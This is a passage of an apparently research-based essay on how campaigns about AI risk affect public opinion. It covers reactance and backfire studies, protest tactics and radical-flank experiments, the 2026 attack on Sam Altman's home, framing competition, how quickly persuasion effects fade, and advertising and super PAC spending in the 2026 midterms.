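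The exceptions mostly concern what people do or intend to do. Guess and Coppock cite two studies by Nyhan, Reifler and their colleagues in which correcting a false belief about vaccines made people already wary of vaccines less willing to get vaccinated. PoliSciData's *Why the 'Backfire Effect' on Flu Vaccines Might Not Hold* describes a replication of the later study and questions whether the effect is real.

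Climate research offers a similar hint of backfire. *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages*, by Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues, tested ten messages with 13,544 Americans. Six changed several attitudes by 1 to 4 percentage points, with little difference between the parties. None increased donations to environmental causes, and one reduced them, according to *Persuasion and Messaging Effects on Climate and Political Attitudes*, a digest of recent papers. With ten messages, there is about a 22% chance that at least one would appear to backfire by luck alone, so this result needs repeating.

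The risk of backfire is therefore a poor reason to withhold facts about AI that people may not like. But most of these experiments gave people evidence or arguments rather than telling them to give up something they enjoy, and reactance theory predicts the most resistance to that kind of demand.

### Studies of resistance involving AI

Experiments that measure reactance to warnings about AI, to AI regulation or to calls for a boycott are hard to find, and there may be none. Researchers have measured reactance to messages from AI, such as chatbots' advice in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) and their feedback in *Polite But Boring?* (2026). *Polite But Boring?* notes that blunt, preachy language can cause reactance even in people who agree with the recommendation. Campaigners who write this way could therefore annoy even readers who are already worried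 about AI.

Warnings about chatbots have done little harm in studies that tested them for other purposes. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), a warning about AI's persuasive power reduced the effect of a political conversation with a chatbot by 48% (95% confidence interval 37% to 59%), whereas a backfire would have made the chatbot more persuasive. The two experiments had 3,208 participants. Trust in AI fell by only 0.8 points out of 100, which was not statistically significant.

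Another warning was less useful but did not clearly backfire. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), people discussed a personal problem with a chatbot that always took their side. Labels changed how they saw the chatbot but not how much it influenced them. Neither kind of warning took a choice away, so both are weak tests of reactance.

Pictures can provoke resistance too. *Realistic AI-generated climate disaster images decrease support for climate action* reports that climate messages with disaster images made people feel their freedom was under threat. This feeling rose by 0.33 points when people took the image for a photograph, 0.68 when they suspected AI had made it, and 0.60 when it was labeled as AI-made. People who felt more threatened had more reactance and were less willing to make sacrifices for the climate. Trust in the source was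 also lower among people who suspected AI or saw the label.

Viewers who suspected that an unlabelled image was AI-made may already have been more distrustful, but that doesn't explain the similar result for labelled images. A group that illustrates warnings about AI with AI-made pictures may face the same problem, and would also look inconsistent. No one seems to have tested this.

The closest real case is a protest by ChatGPT users in August 2025, when OpenAI made GPT-5 the standard model and removed an older one, GPT-4o, for most users. Thousands complained online, and within days the company brought GPT-4o back as an option. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 posts with the hashtag #keep4o. About 27% expressed an emotional attachment to the model, and 13% described relying on it for work or other tasks. One user compared the company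 to a "tyrant parent" who takes away a child's plate.

Posts that mentioned a loss of choice were more likely than other posts to demand rights or a say in the decision (28% vs. 15%), but not clearly more likely to express grief or betrayal. Lai considers this consistent with reactance, which should make people demand their freedom back and not just mourn what they lost.

The pattern depends on very few posts. Of the 31 that used coercive words such as "forced", 16 demanded rights. Of the 41 that described the removal of a choice in plainer terms, only six did, the same share as among posts that said little or nothing about choice. The posts came from 381 accounts, so a few angry people could have written many of the 31. Some users may also be more likely to talk about both force and rights. The study shows how committed users can respond to a threatened freedom, but it didn't measure how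 they felt or compare them with users who kept their model.

### Which AI messages threaten a freedom

The following predictions apply reactance theory to AI and are untested. An attack on an AI company doesn't threaten most readers' freedom. They can learn that OpenAI tested its agents carelessly and still use whatever they like. Even the word "must" probably won't provoke reactance when it isn't aimed at them. "OpenAI must let outsiders inspect its safeguards" is an order to the company, unlike "You must delete ChatGPT."

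| Message | Freedom at stake for the reader | Likely resistance |
|---|---|---|
| "OpenAI tested its agents carelessly" | None for most people | Low, except among people who identify with the company |
| "AI companies must pass safety tests" | Little, unless tests delay a product they want | Low |
| "Stop developing more powerful AI" | Use of products that don't yet exist | Higher among people who expect large benefits or work on them |
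| "Stop using ChatGPT" | Choice of a product they use now | Higher among users, especially heavy ones |
| "Ban AI companions" | Use of something some people are attached to | High among those people |

Attacks can still cause some reactance through their wording. *Strategies and motives for resistance to persuasion* points out that people also value the freedom to form their own opinion, or to have none. A message such as "Anyone who still trusts these companies is a fool" puts pressure on that freedom even though it asks for no action.

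Support for environmental measures can shrink when they affect people's own lives. *When Visual Communication Backfires* cites Swiss figures showing that 81% of people would pay more for local and seasonal food, but only 40% would give up their car. In polls on AI, support for safety standards may be high partly because the standards bind companies. That support is weak evidence of how people would respond to limits on their own use of AI.

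Resistance to a ban may also be strongest before it begins. Becker (2025), writing for the Technical University of Munich, describes experiments in which researchers told some people that restrictive measures were already in place and others that they were still to come. The first group thought less about their personal losses and more about the benefits to society. If people respond to AI rules the same way, a poll taken during a campaign for a ban could overstate how much they would mind living with it. GPT-4o's users might be an exception, since their anger began when they lost the model.

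### Heavy users, technology workers and partisans

People who use chatbots all day have the most to lose from a boycott or ban, and a poll of the general public could miss their reaction. Suppose these heavy users are 10% of the public, and a boycott call moves them 5 points away from the campaign while moving everyone else 3 points towards it. The average would still rise by 2.2 points. A survey experiment with 2,000 people would include only about 200 heavy users, half of whom would see the message. If answers had a standard deviation of 25 points, the experiment could reliably detect a difference among heavy users only if it were about 10 points or more, twice the shift in this example.

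The same users may welcome criticism of a company. The people who protested over GPT-4o were angry with OpenAI, and a campaign could tell them that the company has too much power over products they depend on. But the campaign would lose their support if it then demanded that the government remove those products.

For technology workers, an attack on their employer threatens their income and their view of themselves more than their freedom. A call to resign threatens their freedom more directly, because it presses them to give up a career. *Strategies and motives for resistance to persuasion* lists reluctance to change and concern about deception, alongside threatened freedom, as motives for resistance. Both seem likely here, since an engineer may want to keep a job she enjoys and can check technical claims that other readers have to take on trust. Telling her that the choice is hers might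 reduce her reactance, but it wouldn't correct an exaggerated claim about her work.

People who identify with the target for political reasons are harder to predict. In both experiments in *When Visual Communication Backfires* (240 and 259 participants), conservatives felt more threatened than liberals by every environmental message. Changing the pictures affected conservatives no more than liberals, so softer images would not have closed the gap. In some polls, the partisan gap in concern about AI is smaller than this, and conservatives in Engagious' focus groups accepted specific safety measures.

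A party label could change this. Guess and Coppock distinguish their results from studies in which people learn the parties' positions, information that can move Democrats and Republicans in opposite directions. A message that presents an attack on Elon Musk as the Democratic position might therefore make some Republicans more favourable to his company, and less favourable to regulating it, than if they had read nothing. Party loyalty, rather than a threat to their freedom, would cause this backfire, so reminding them that they can make up their own minds would probably do little to prevent it.

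## Confrontational protest and violence

Protests warn people about a risk, but people also judge how the protesters behave. Activists who block the doors of an AI company may get their message onto the news but also make viewers dislike them. This problem is far more serious when someone who shares a movement's fears turns to violence.

### AI protest groups and the case for confrontation

PauseAI, founded in 2023, campaigns for an international halt to developing the most powerful AI systems and holds legal demonstrations. In June 2025 its supporters staged a mock trial of Google DeepMind outside the company's London office. Stop AI, a smaller group, wants a permanent ban on AI more capable than humans. It has blocked the entrance to OpenAI's offices in San Francisco, and police have arrested several of its members. In September 2025 the activist Guido Reichstadter went on hunger strike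 outside Anthropic's offices.

Opponents of data centres have mostly used ordinary local politics. In April 2026 a town of 12,000 people near St. Louis voted out every incumbent on its council after they approved a data centre, according to Fortune (2026).

No published poll seems to have measured how any of these protests affected public opinion, so campaigners have to argue from the experience of other movements. In a 2023 online debate, Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI US, drew on her experience of animal advocacy. Most people worried about AI risk had so far worked quietly with companies and officials, and she wanted some of them to put pressure on the industry from outside. She argued that radical vegans can make it easier for more moderate campaigners to be heard, and that people may believe they hate PETA, an animal rights group known for its stunts, while gradually adopting some of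 its views. Elmore thought AI campaigners could achieve a lot with mild protests because hardly anyone had tried them. She ruled out violence but left open the possibility of using hostile tactics later.

One critic in the debate supported public advocacy but feared that hostile groups would damage the reputation of moderate ones. He had met people who wouldn't listen to his arguments about animal welfare because other vegans had sworn at them. He also warned that hostility can escalate into threats and violence. Founders lose control of a movement's tone as it grows, he argued, and a considerate group can become confrontational more easily than the reverse. His model was Martin Luther King, who condemned racism without hostility. But King's movement also broke laws and blocked roads, so the example supports a civil tone more clearly than avoiding disruption.

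### The activist's dilemma

Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff (2020), in *The activist's dilemma*, tested how people respond to "extreme" protests, which they defined as those that harm others, cause major disruption, or both. This covers blocking a motorway as well as threatening someone. Their six experiments had 3,399 participants, according to the Spanish-language website Psyciencia. Participants read about either a moderate or an extreme protest by movements on the left and right, including campaigns for animal rights and against abortion.

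In all six experiments, extreme protest reduced support for the movement, and in five it also reduced support for the movement's central cause. Sympathisers reacted much as everyone else did. Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that conservatives turned against activists who blocked the entrance to an abortion clinic, and liberals turned against demonstrators who stopped Donald Trump's supporters from reaching a rally. Feinberg says in a university summary, *Extreme action costs popular support for protest movements, new study finds* (2020), that the extreme anti-Trump protest even made people more willing to support Trump.

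Feinberg and colleagues explain the loss of support as a chain of reactions. If activists block a bridge to protest against AI, for example, someone reading about it might think they have wronged the drivers and feel less emotional connection with the activists. The reader then sees the activists less as people like her, and so supports them less. The last three experiments measured each reaction, and the results fit this order. But the researchers randomised only the protest, so some people may have disliked the activists first and called their behaviour immoral afterwards.

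Activists don't seem to expect this. In a pilot study of 121 activists, 114 were at least somewhat willing to take extreme action, and they tended to believe it would increase public support. They may have had good reasons to favour it anyway. Extreme protests put pressure on institutions and attract news coverage. PsyPost (2020) also quotes the researchers as saying some protesters act to express themselves, without calculating the long-term effects.

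Activists face a dilemma because the same action can attract attention and reduce support. The experiments measured only the effect on support, because every participant had to read about a protest. Suppose a real march reaches 1% of the public and raises support among those people by 2 points, while a blockade reaches 50% and lowers support among them by 1 point. Average support across the public would rise by 0.02 points after the march and fall by 0.5 points after the blockade. Attention therefore makes an unpopular protest more damaging to support, and the movement gains only if the publicity has some other benefit, such as making the issue more salient.

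That gain could matter more for AI than for many other causes, because large majorities already support safety rules for AI companies but AI ranks low among voters' priorities. Feinberg has suggested that a little-known movement might begin with extreme actions and become moderate later. Elmore's critic would reply that a group can't easily shed a hostile reputation. The experiments didn't track anyone's opinion of a movement over time.

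Later research casts some doubt on whether extreme protest reduces support for the cause itself. Anthropocene Magazine (2025) describes two studies by Nylund and colleagues, with 178 Australian psychology students in one and 511 people in the UK in the other. Participants read about climate activists who either held a peaceful rally or blockaded a property and spray-painted it. The extreme protest made people dislike the activists, but the researchers found no evidence that it reduced support for the wider climate movement or for climate action. However, if half the British participants read about each kind of protest, that study could reliably detect only differences of at least about 0.25 standard deviations, so it could have missed a small drop in support.

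### How radical groups affect moderate ones

Elmore and her critic disagreed about the *radical flank effect*, in which the actions of a movement's more extreme groups change support for its moderate ones. The effect is positive when the moderates gain support because they look more reasonable by comparison, and negative when they lose support because people associate them with the radicals.

*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) tested both possibilities in two experiments, one on animal rights with 1,116 Americans and one on climate change with 1,656. Participants first read about a group whose agenda and tactics the researchers varied separately. In the climate experiment, the group wanted either to phase out many uses of fossil fuels over 15 years or to end all use within one year. It used either marches and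 teaching events, or damaged fossil fuel companies' property and threw stones and bottles at employees' cars. All participants then read the same description of a second, moderate group that lobbied governments and demonstrated peacefully.

The table shows how people judged this moderate group, depending on the tactics of the group they had read about first.

| Judgement of the moderate group | Animal rights (1–7): first group moderate | Animal rights: first group radical | Climate (100-point scale): first group moderate | Climate: first group radical |
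|---|---|---|---|---|
| How radical its tactics seem | 2.28 | 2.15 | 19.1 | 14.9 |
| Identification with it | 4.09 | 4.44 | 53.8 | 59.0 |
| Support for it | 5.01 | 5.25 | 69.3 | 73.2 |
| Willingness to act for it | – | – | 48.9 | 53.1 |

Radical tactics raised support for the moderate group by about 0.14 standard deviations in both experiments. The 95% confidence interval for the moderate climate group's gain runs from about 1 to 6.5 points, so the true gain could be very small. The radical groups lost much more support than the moderate groups gained. In the animal rights experiment, radical tactics reduced support for the group using them by 0.95 points, about four times the moderate group's gain of 0.24.

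A radical agenda reduced support for the first group even more (by 1.93 points) but did not significantly increase support for the moderates. Radical tactics may also help moderates less when the radicals' demands are extreme too. In the animal rights experiment, radical tactics raised support for the moderates by 0.42 points when the first group had a moderate agenda and by 0.05 when it had a radical one. In the climate experiment, the gains were 5.1 and 2.6. Neither difference was statistically significant, but the pattern is relevant to AI because a group that blocks doors may also want a permanent ban.

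Simpson and colleagues acknowledge that their method may favour a positive effect. Participants read about the two groups within minutes of each other, which made the contrast between them unusually clear. If they had heard about the groups weeks apart, they might have mixed them up. No one in the experiments tried to link the groups, as a real movement's opponents often do. No participant read about the moderate group alone, so the results don't show whether moderates do better beside a radical group than with no other group. They show only that moderates do better beside a radical group than beside another moderate one.

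Support for the wider cause didn't change in either experiment. A positive radical flank effect may therefore bring a moderate group new supporters without making its policy more likely to be adopted.

*The Radical Flank*, by Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, replicated only part of the result. When 485 people read about a campaign over sustainable food at a British university, a radical flank increased support for the moderates. When 455 people read about an American campaign against fracking, it instead reduced support for the radicals. People who sympathised with the cause reacted more strongly to the tactics.

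### Just Stop Oil and other real campaigns

Researchers have also studied real groups, because invented ones have no history. In November 2022, the British climate group Just Stop Oil disrupted the M25, the motorway around London, for five days. Social Change Lab, a research organisation, had the polling firm YouGov survey 1,741 people just before the protests and 1,415 of them again in the two weeks afterwards. Markus Ostarek and colleagues published the study in a journal in 2024.

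Support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. People whose awareness of Just Stop Oil increased most also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth. For each additional point of awareness, support rose by 0.09 points (p = 0.007) and identification with the group by 0.14 (p = 0.004).

These effects are tiny. Average awareness rose by 0.21 points, which would account for a rise in support of 0.21 × 0.09, or about 0.02 points. Average support actually rose by 0.06 points, so awareness of the protesters explains about a third of the rise. In its first report on the survey, Social Change Lab equates the 2.6-percentage-point increase with 1.75 million people, but the analysis doesn't support attributing the whole increase to the protest.

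The annual UN climate summit, COP27, took place during the same fortnight and might have led some people to follow climate news more closely, hear more about Just Stop Oil and become warmer towards Friends of the Earth. The researchers argue that this can't be the whole explanation, because increased awareness of Just Stop Oil was not associated with increased support for climate policies. The relation was slightly negative and not significant (p = 0.19). This result helps their case for a radical flank effect but is discouraging for the protesters, who wanted policy change. Weak evidence also suggested that the protests reduced policy support among people who already felt distant from Friends of the Earth.

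*Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience* (Berglund, Davis and Finnerty, 2026) covers Just Stop Oil's whole three-year campaign. The group's small actions got more newspaper coverage than far larger peaceful marches. In July 2023, after protests at Wimbledon and other events, 427 articles on sport mentioned climate change, compared with a monthly average of 157. But newspapers most often filed stories about the group under civil unrest and crime, and the *Daily Mail* called its members "eco-zealots" or similar in about a third of its articles on them.

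The researchers found that Just Stop Oil raised the salience of its specific demand, an end to new oil and gas licences, without turning the public against climate policy. Its effect on support for climate activism was less clear. AI protesters might also raise the salience of a demand if they make one specific demand. However, people in Britain already knew a great deal about climate change and the groups that campaign on it. Opinions of AI groups are probably less settled, so first impressions could influence them more.

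In Germany, the effect of radical climate protest on views of moderate activists depended on the outlet's politics and faded quickly. In *Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes*, Mayrhofer, Fassnacht and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify 2,376 news articles and 225,121 readers' comments. They studied how coverage of Last Generation, which blocked roads, related to views of Fridays for Future, which held authorised marches. In the month after heavier coverage of Last Generation, news articles and comments in left-leaning outlets were more favourable to Fridays for Future than its own coverage would predict, while comments in right-leaning outlets were less favourable. These patterns did not last over longer periods.

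People who comment on news sites aren't typical readers, and the study can't prove that the coverage changed their views. But it suggests that Elmore and her critic could both be right about different audiences. The split might be smaller for AI, where concern is less tied to party, unless one party starts to see the protesters as opponents.

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Early on 10 April 2026, someone threw a firebomb at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco and set an outside gate on fire. No one was hurt. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, at OpenAI's headquarters, where he had allegedly threatened to burn down the building. According to the authorities, he had written of humanity's "impending extinction" and threatened the heads of several AI companies (*Man Charged in Attack on Sam Altman's Home*, Associated Press via Newsmax, 2026).

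State prosecutors charged him with the attempted murder of Altman and a security guard, attempted arson and attempted criminal threats, which carry sentences from 19 years to life. He also faces federal charges over an unregistered firearm and the use of explosives. He pleaded not guilty to the state charges on 5 May. His lawyer blames a mental health crisis and says the defendant had publicly supported peaceful measures against the danger of AI, according to WTOP News' *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s home pleads not guilty* (2026). The judge ordered a mental health evaluation. On 8 July a judge set a date for the preliminary hearing, where prosecutors have to show that they have enough evidence for a trial, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026).

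PauseAI said he had no role in the group but had joined its Discord forum about two years earlier. He posted about 34 messages there. The group said none explicitly called for violence, though one was "ambiguous". The Future of Life Institute, which also warns of extinction, condemned the attack.

A week later, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said that some of the conversation about AI was "not necessarily responsible" and that putting such ideas into the world had consequences. Angelo (2026), in *OpenAI policy chief says AI companies ‘need to do a much better’*, reports that Lehane criticised both "doomers" and people who promise lives of leisure by the beach. He wanted companies to do a better job of explaining how AI will benefit people.

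Others blamed the industry. The New Republic's *The AI Industry Is Discovering That the Public Hates It* (2026) condemns the violence but argues that Altman and Dario Amodei fed public anger by talking for years about extinction and lost jobs. Altman asked people to calm the debate, and Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* asks who inflamed it.

This dispute mixes together three questions that need separate answers: whether warnings helped cause the attack, whether the attack changed public concern about AI, and whether it changed opinion of safety groups.

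### Whether warnings contributed

If the prosecutors' account of the defendant's writings is right, warnings about extinction probably influenced whom he saw as a threat. He might still have been violent without them. His lawyer's explanation that he was in a mental health crisis is compatible with the warnings having influenced him, because a person in crisis may act on an idea that others discuss peacefully.

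The accounts also point to different kinds of message. Altman suggested that a critical New Yorker profile published that week may have played a part, according to SFist's *20-Year-Old Texas Man Accused of Firebombing Sam Altman's House Enters Not Guilty* (2026). The profile attacked Altman's honesty, while the writings the authorities found were about extinction. The defendant had joined PauseAI's forum long before the profile appeared, so the profile probably did not start his interest in AI risk, though it could have influenced the choice of target or date.

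Three days before the firebombing in San Francisco, someone fired 13 shots into the home of an Indianapolis councilman who supported a data centre, and left a note reading "No Data Centers". If the note, which concerned a local building project, stated the gunman's real motive, people can turn violent over AI without any warning about extinction. Two days after the firebombing, someone fired a gun near Altman's property, but it was unclear whether Altman was the target, according to a second report by Fortune (2026).

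Survey experiments can't show whether warnings about AI risk cause violence, because such violence is too rare. If 50 million people have heard that AI could kill everyone and one of them attacks an executive because of it, the risk is one in 50 million, which no experiment could detect. Polls show only what people believe about causes. PRRI's *Political Violence Webinar Slides 2026* (2026) reports that 53% of 5,735 Americans surveyed in late 2025 said harsh and violent language in politics contributes a lot to violence. The question didn't mention AI, and a sober warning about extinction is not violent language.

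Lehane's claim also combines causing harm with being responsible for it. A true warning can have a terrible consequence, but people may still be right to give it if silence would be more dangerous. They can reduce the risk of violence by clearly rejecting it and not describing executives as murderers whom someone has to stop. Company leaders who predict catastrophe have the same duty to reduce that risk.

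### Whether the attack changed public opinion

No pollster appears to have published results for the same question about AI asked immediately before and after the attack. The attack could have raised or lowered concern. News reports repeated the warning about extinction to many people who rarely think about it, but they linked that warning to an alleged attempted murder, which may have made the fear look unreasonable.

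The New Republic cites falling enthusiasm for AI as part of the same backlash, but researchers collected those data before the attack. Quinnipiac's figures on harm in daily life were nearly identical in March and September, but they don't show whether the attack affected concern. A short-lived change in April could have disappeared by September, and later incidents such as the Hugging Face break-in would have hidden any lasting effect.

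Social media comments are a poor measure of public concern about AI risk. Angelo quotes people who called for the suspect's release and sees their comments as a sign of widespread fear, at least online. But people who are pleased by an attack have more reason to comment than people who are quietly horrified, and the comments may express anger at a rich executive rather than fear of AI.

There is no comparable polling on PauseAI or other safety groups either. General surveys suggest that any group the public connected with the attack would lose support. In PRRI's *Political Violence in America*, only 7% of Americans said that damaging or destroying property was justified as a form of protest. In YouGov's *Political Violence and Free Speech* (2026), a survey of 1,115 adults less than three weeks after the attack, 84% said politicians are never justified in calling for violence against their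 enemies. PolitiFact reports that experts warn recent events affect answers to such questions, so neither figure measures a reaction to this attack.

The main uncertainty is whether people will connect the attack with PauseAI. The activist's dilemma applies most directly to a movement's own protests, and PauseAI did not organise this attack. Simpson and colleagues found that even stone-throwing by one group could help another, but their participants could easily tell the two groups apart. Many Americans have probably never heard of PauseAI, and people who first read its name in a crime report may find it harder to see the group as the peaceful alternative. PauseAI's condemnation of the attack might prevent this, while opponents who mention the Discord messages could make it more likely.

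An experiment could still measure both influences. Researchers could randomly assign people to four groups. The first would read a neutral description of PauseAI, and the second would read the same description with an account of the attack. The third and fourth would read both of these, but the third would also read PauseAI's condemnation, and the fourth an opponent's attempt to link PauseAI to the suspect. Detecting a difference as small as the moderates' gain in Simpson and colleagues' experiments would take about 820 people in each group.

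## Opposing campaigns and how long effects last

In most experiments on AI messages, people read one text because a researcher asked them to, then answer questions a few minutes later. Outside an experiment, people ignore most messages, hear the other side's reply and forget much of what they read. A rough estimate of a message's effect on the whole public is:

effect on the public = share who see it × effect on those people × share of the effect that lasts

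If a campaign reaches 20% of adults and shifts their opinion by 5 points, and half of that shift lasts, average public opinion moves by 0.2 × 5 × 0.5 = 0.5 points. Even this estimate assumes that people who choose to watch a message respond like people who are required to watch it. People who choose to watch a warning about AI may already be worried, so their concern has less room to rise.

Experiments can also underestimate the effect of warnings about AI. By 2026, most participants, including those in the control group, have already heard such warnings. An experiment therefore measures the effect of one more warning, which could be close to zero even if the earlier ones had a large and lasting effect.

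### When people hear both sides

The political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman tested opposing frames in *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007). One experiment concerned a plan to limit urban growth. They first found that people considered protecting open space a strong argument for the plan and its economic cost a strong argument against it. Weaker arguments were that the plan would build community and that voters weren't competent to decide the issue. Participants then read different combinations of these arguments.

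When people read two strong frames on opposite sides, the effects roughly cancelled out, leaving their opinions close to those of people who had read neither. When a strong frame was paired with an opposing weak one, opinions moved toward the strong one, and repeating the weak one made little difference.

No published experiment appears to have tested opposing frames on AI in this way. In the experiment with long articles, the article on risks lowered ratings of AI's effects on daily life by 0.80 points, and the article on benefits raised them by 0.40. If the effects added up, someone who read both would be 0.40 points more negative than someone who read neither. But each participant read only one article, and a stronger argument might leave the weaker one with no effect. Engagious' focus groups disbelieved many of an imagined opponent's promises about AI, which slightly supports this last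 possibility.

The effect of opposing messages depends on their timing. Chong and Druckman's *Dynamic Public Opinion* (2010) again found that opposing messages cancelled out when people received them together. When days or weeks separated the messages, most people gave more weight to the latest one because the effect of the earlier one had faded. But people who had thought carefully about the first message and formed an opinion as they read it kept that opinion and gave the later message less weight. Their *Counter-Framing Effects* similarly reports that people motivated to form strong opinions from the first frame tend to defend them against a reply.

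Druckman, Fein and Leeper (2012) note that most framing research covers a single point in time. They ran an experiment on health care policy over several sessions and let some participants choose what to read. Those participants held on to the first frame they saw and rejected later ones, much like people who had received the first frame several times. They apparently looked for information that matched the view they had already formed.

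These results suggest that the best time for a campaigner to speak could depend on how engaged the audience is. Someone who half-watches a warning about AI in September and a cheerful advertisement for a chatbot in October will probably lean towards the advertisement, so speaking last matters more with them. Speaking first matters more with someone who reads about the Hugging Face break-in, argues about it with friends and starts following the subject, because any company may then find it hard to win them back.

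### How quickly effects fade

*How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?* (Gerber, Gimpel and colleagues, 2011) reports the best-known test of how quickly the effects of advertising fade. In 2006, Texas Governor Rick Perry's re-election campaign let the researchers decide at random when its television ads began in each media market and how much advertising ran. Interviewers questioned about 1,000 registered voters a day. The ads strongly affected voting preferences, but the effect faded within a week or two.

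The effects of written arguments can last longer. Coppock, Ekins and Kirby tested five newspaper opinion articles in *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion* (2018). The articles moved readers' views by about half a point on a seven-point scale, and an effect remained a month later. This may be partly because an article gives more reasons than a 30-second advertisement. The Texas voters were also choosing between candidates in a campaign where opponents were advertising, whereas readers of an article on a minor policy may hear nothing more about it.

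A simple model of decay uses a half-life, the time in which an effect shrinks by half:

E(t) = E₀ × (1/2)^(t/h)

E₀ is the effect immediately after the message, t is the time since then, and h is the half-life. An initial effect of 5 points falls to 0.3 points after four weeks if the half-life is one week, and to 4 points if it is 90 days. Hoes and Gilardi asked their questions right after people had read about AI, as did Hou and colleagues, so their results are compatible with either half-life.

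Measuring how long an effect lasts requires surveying the same people again, with a larger sample than is needed to detect the initial effect. If 400 people per group are enough to detect the initial effect, detecting it after one half-life, when it is half as large, takes 1,600 per group. Researchers have to recruit more than that at the start because some people won't take the second survey.

### The Harvard event

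In March 2026, about 180 people attended a public event at Harvard University about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Soares spoke for 13 minutes, the Harvard physicist Greg Kestin questioned him for 35, and the audience asked questions for another 13. The two men surveyed the audience before and after the event and published the results as *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026).

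For the main question, respondents estimated how likely AI was to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, assuming that companies could proceed largely unimpeded. Among the 89 people whose two surveys could be matched, the median estimate rose from 50% to 70%.

That jump looks larger than the change in most people's answers. Respondents chose one of seven ranges, and Kestin and Soares represent the median range by its midpoint. The median moved from "40–60%" to "60–80%", but it can move up a whole range when only a few people cross the boundary. The mean, also calculated from midpoints, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of respondents chose the same range both times.

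Still, 29 people moved up and only six moved down, which is very unlikely to be due to chance. The table shows who moved, except for one respondent who had heard nothing about the subject before.

| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
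| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Newcomers' views shifted most, as expected if the arguments were new to them, though the figure for experts comes from only two people. The survey also asked about familiarity only after the event, which may have changed how people judged their prior knowledge. Someone who had just heard a dozen unfamiliar arguments might decide she had known only "a little", while someone who heard nothing new might rate himself an expert.

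The survey had no control group, so it can't separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of asking people the same question twice in one evening, the second time just after a speaker had argued for a high answer. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that people may have felt social pressure, which anonymous answers reduce but don't remove. Half the audience is missing from the matched results. Forty people answered only the first survey, and if some of them left or lost interest because they were unconvinced, the average change is too high. Nobody surveyed the audience again later, so the change could have faded within a week.

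The audience was also unusual. Before Soares spoke, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. People who attend a talk about human extinction may be more open to the argument than average, in which case the event would be less persuasive elsewhere. But nearly half had already heard a great deal about the subject, and a less informed audience might have changed its views more.

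Kestin raised objections during the conversation, such as that language models learn from human writing and may therefore understand human values better. But he was a moderator and Soares could answer each point, whereas Chong and Druckman's results concern opposing arguments that each get a fair hearing. A debate between Soares and an equally skilled opponent might have moved the audience less, or in the other direction.

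An easy improvement would be to survey a random half of the audience before the talk, the other half after it, and everyone by email a month later. If the standard deviation is 25 points, detecting a 6-point difference would take about 280 people per group, or a little over three events of this size if everyone answers.

### The advertising contest of 2026

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extinction risk, began an $8 million advertising campaign in the US in early 2026. Combs describes two of its 60-second advertisements in *Protect what's human*. In one, a narrator asks whether the next generation will be able to think for themselves, and says that machines can't raise children. In the other, a narrator praises the hands that built America, and the advertisement ends with a written appeal to viewers to regulate AI. Megan Garcia, who sued two technology companies after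 her son killed himself following long conversations with a chatbot, endorsed the campaign.

The institute had recently organised a petition for a ban on superintelligence, but the lines Combs quotes are about children and work. Trippenbach and colleagues recommend this approach, based on what people say would make them act. The institute could have tested the advice by choosing at random which media markets saw the advertisements first, as Perry's campaign did, and comparing concern and policy support between them. No such results seem to have been published. The budget was about three cents per American adult, so even a well-made campaign might have had an effect too small to measure.

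AI companies also advertise, usually to sell a product. OpenAI's first Super Bowl advertisement, in 2025, presented ChatGPT as the latest in a line of inventions that included fire and the wheel. An advertisement like this gives viewers something else to think of when a pollster asks about AI, though it doesn't answer warnings about extinction. No one seems to have published a measurement of its effect on concern either.

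The largest sums went into elections. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026) reports that Leading the Future, the super PAC network that wants light federal regulation, spent at least $54 million on the midterms, and that Public First, its Anthropic-backed rival, spent more than $63 million by its own count. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, cites a tracker with a lower total of $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats.

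Most of this money wasn't spent on telling people about AI. A network can help or hurt a candidate on whatever issue works best, and in Texas most of the AI super PACs' advertisements didn't explicitly mention AI. Such an advertisement will do little to change viewers' concern about AI, even if it changes their vote. It may be aimed as much at other politicians as at voters. Sledge (2026) explains in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that the AI groups copied a cryptocurrency super PAC that used a huge fund to punish candidates who wanted regulation. A legislator who watches a colleague lose may decide to avoid the subject.

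Build American AI, a non-profit arm of Leading the Future, can run advertisements about AI policy itself without disclosing its donors, according to *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026). These would be closer to a direct reply to the Future of Life Institute, but no public measurement of their effect exists either.

Leading the Future lost some financial support over its attack on Alex Bores, who had written New York's AI safety law. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a planned $25 million donation to the group after his own employees protested. Ron Conway, its only named Democratic funder, said he would not give again. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) quotes Bores as saying that the spending had "really served to elevate the issue of AI". As a defeated candidate, he has reason to think so, and there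 seem to be no polls of the district from before and after the advertisements to test his claim.

### What the midterm results can show

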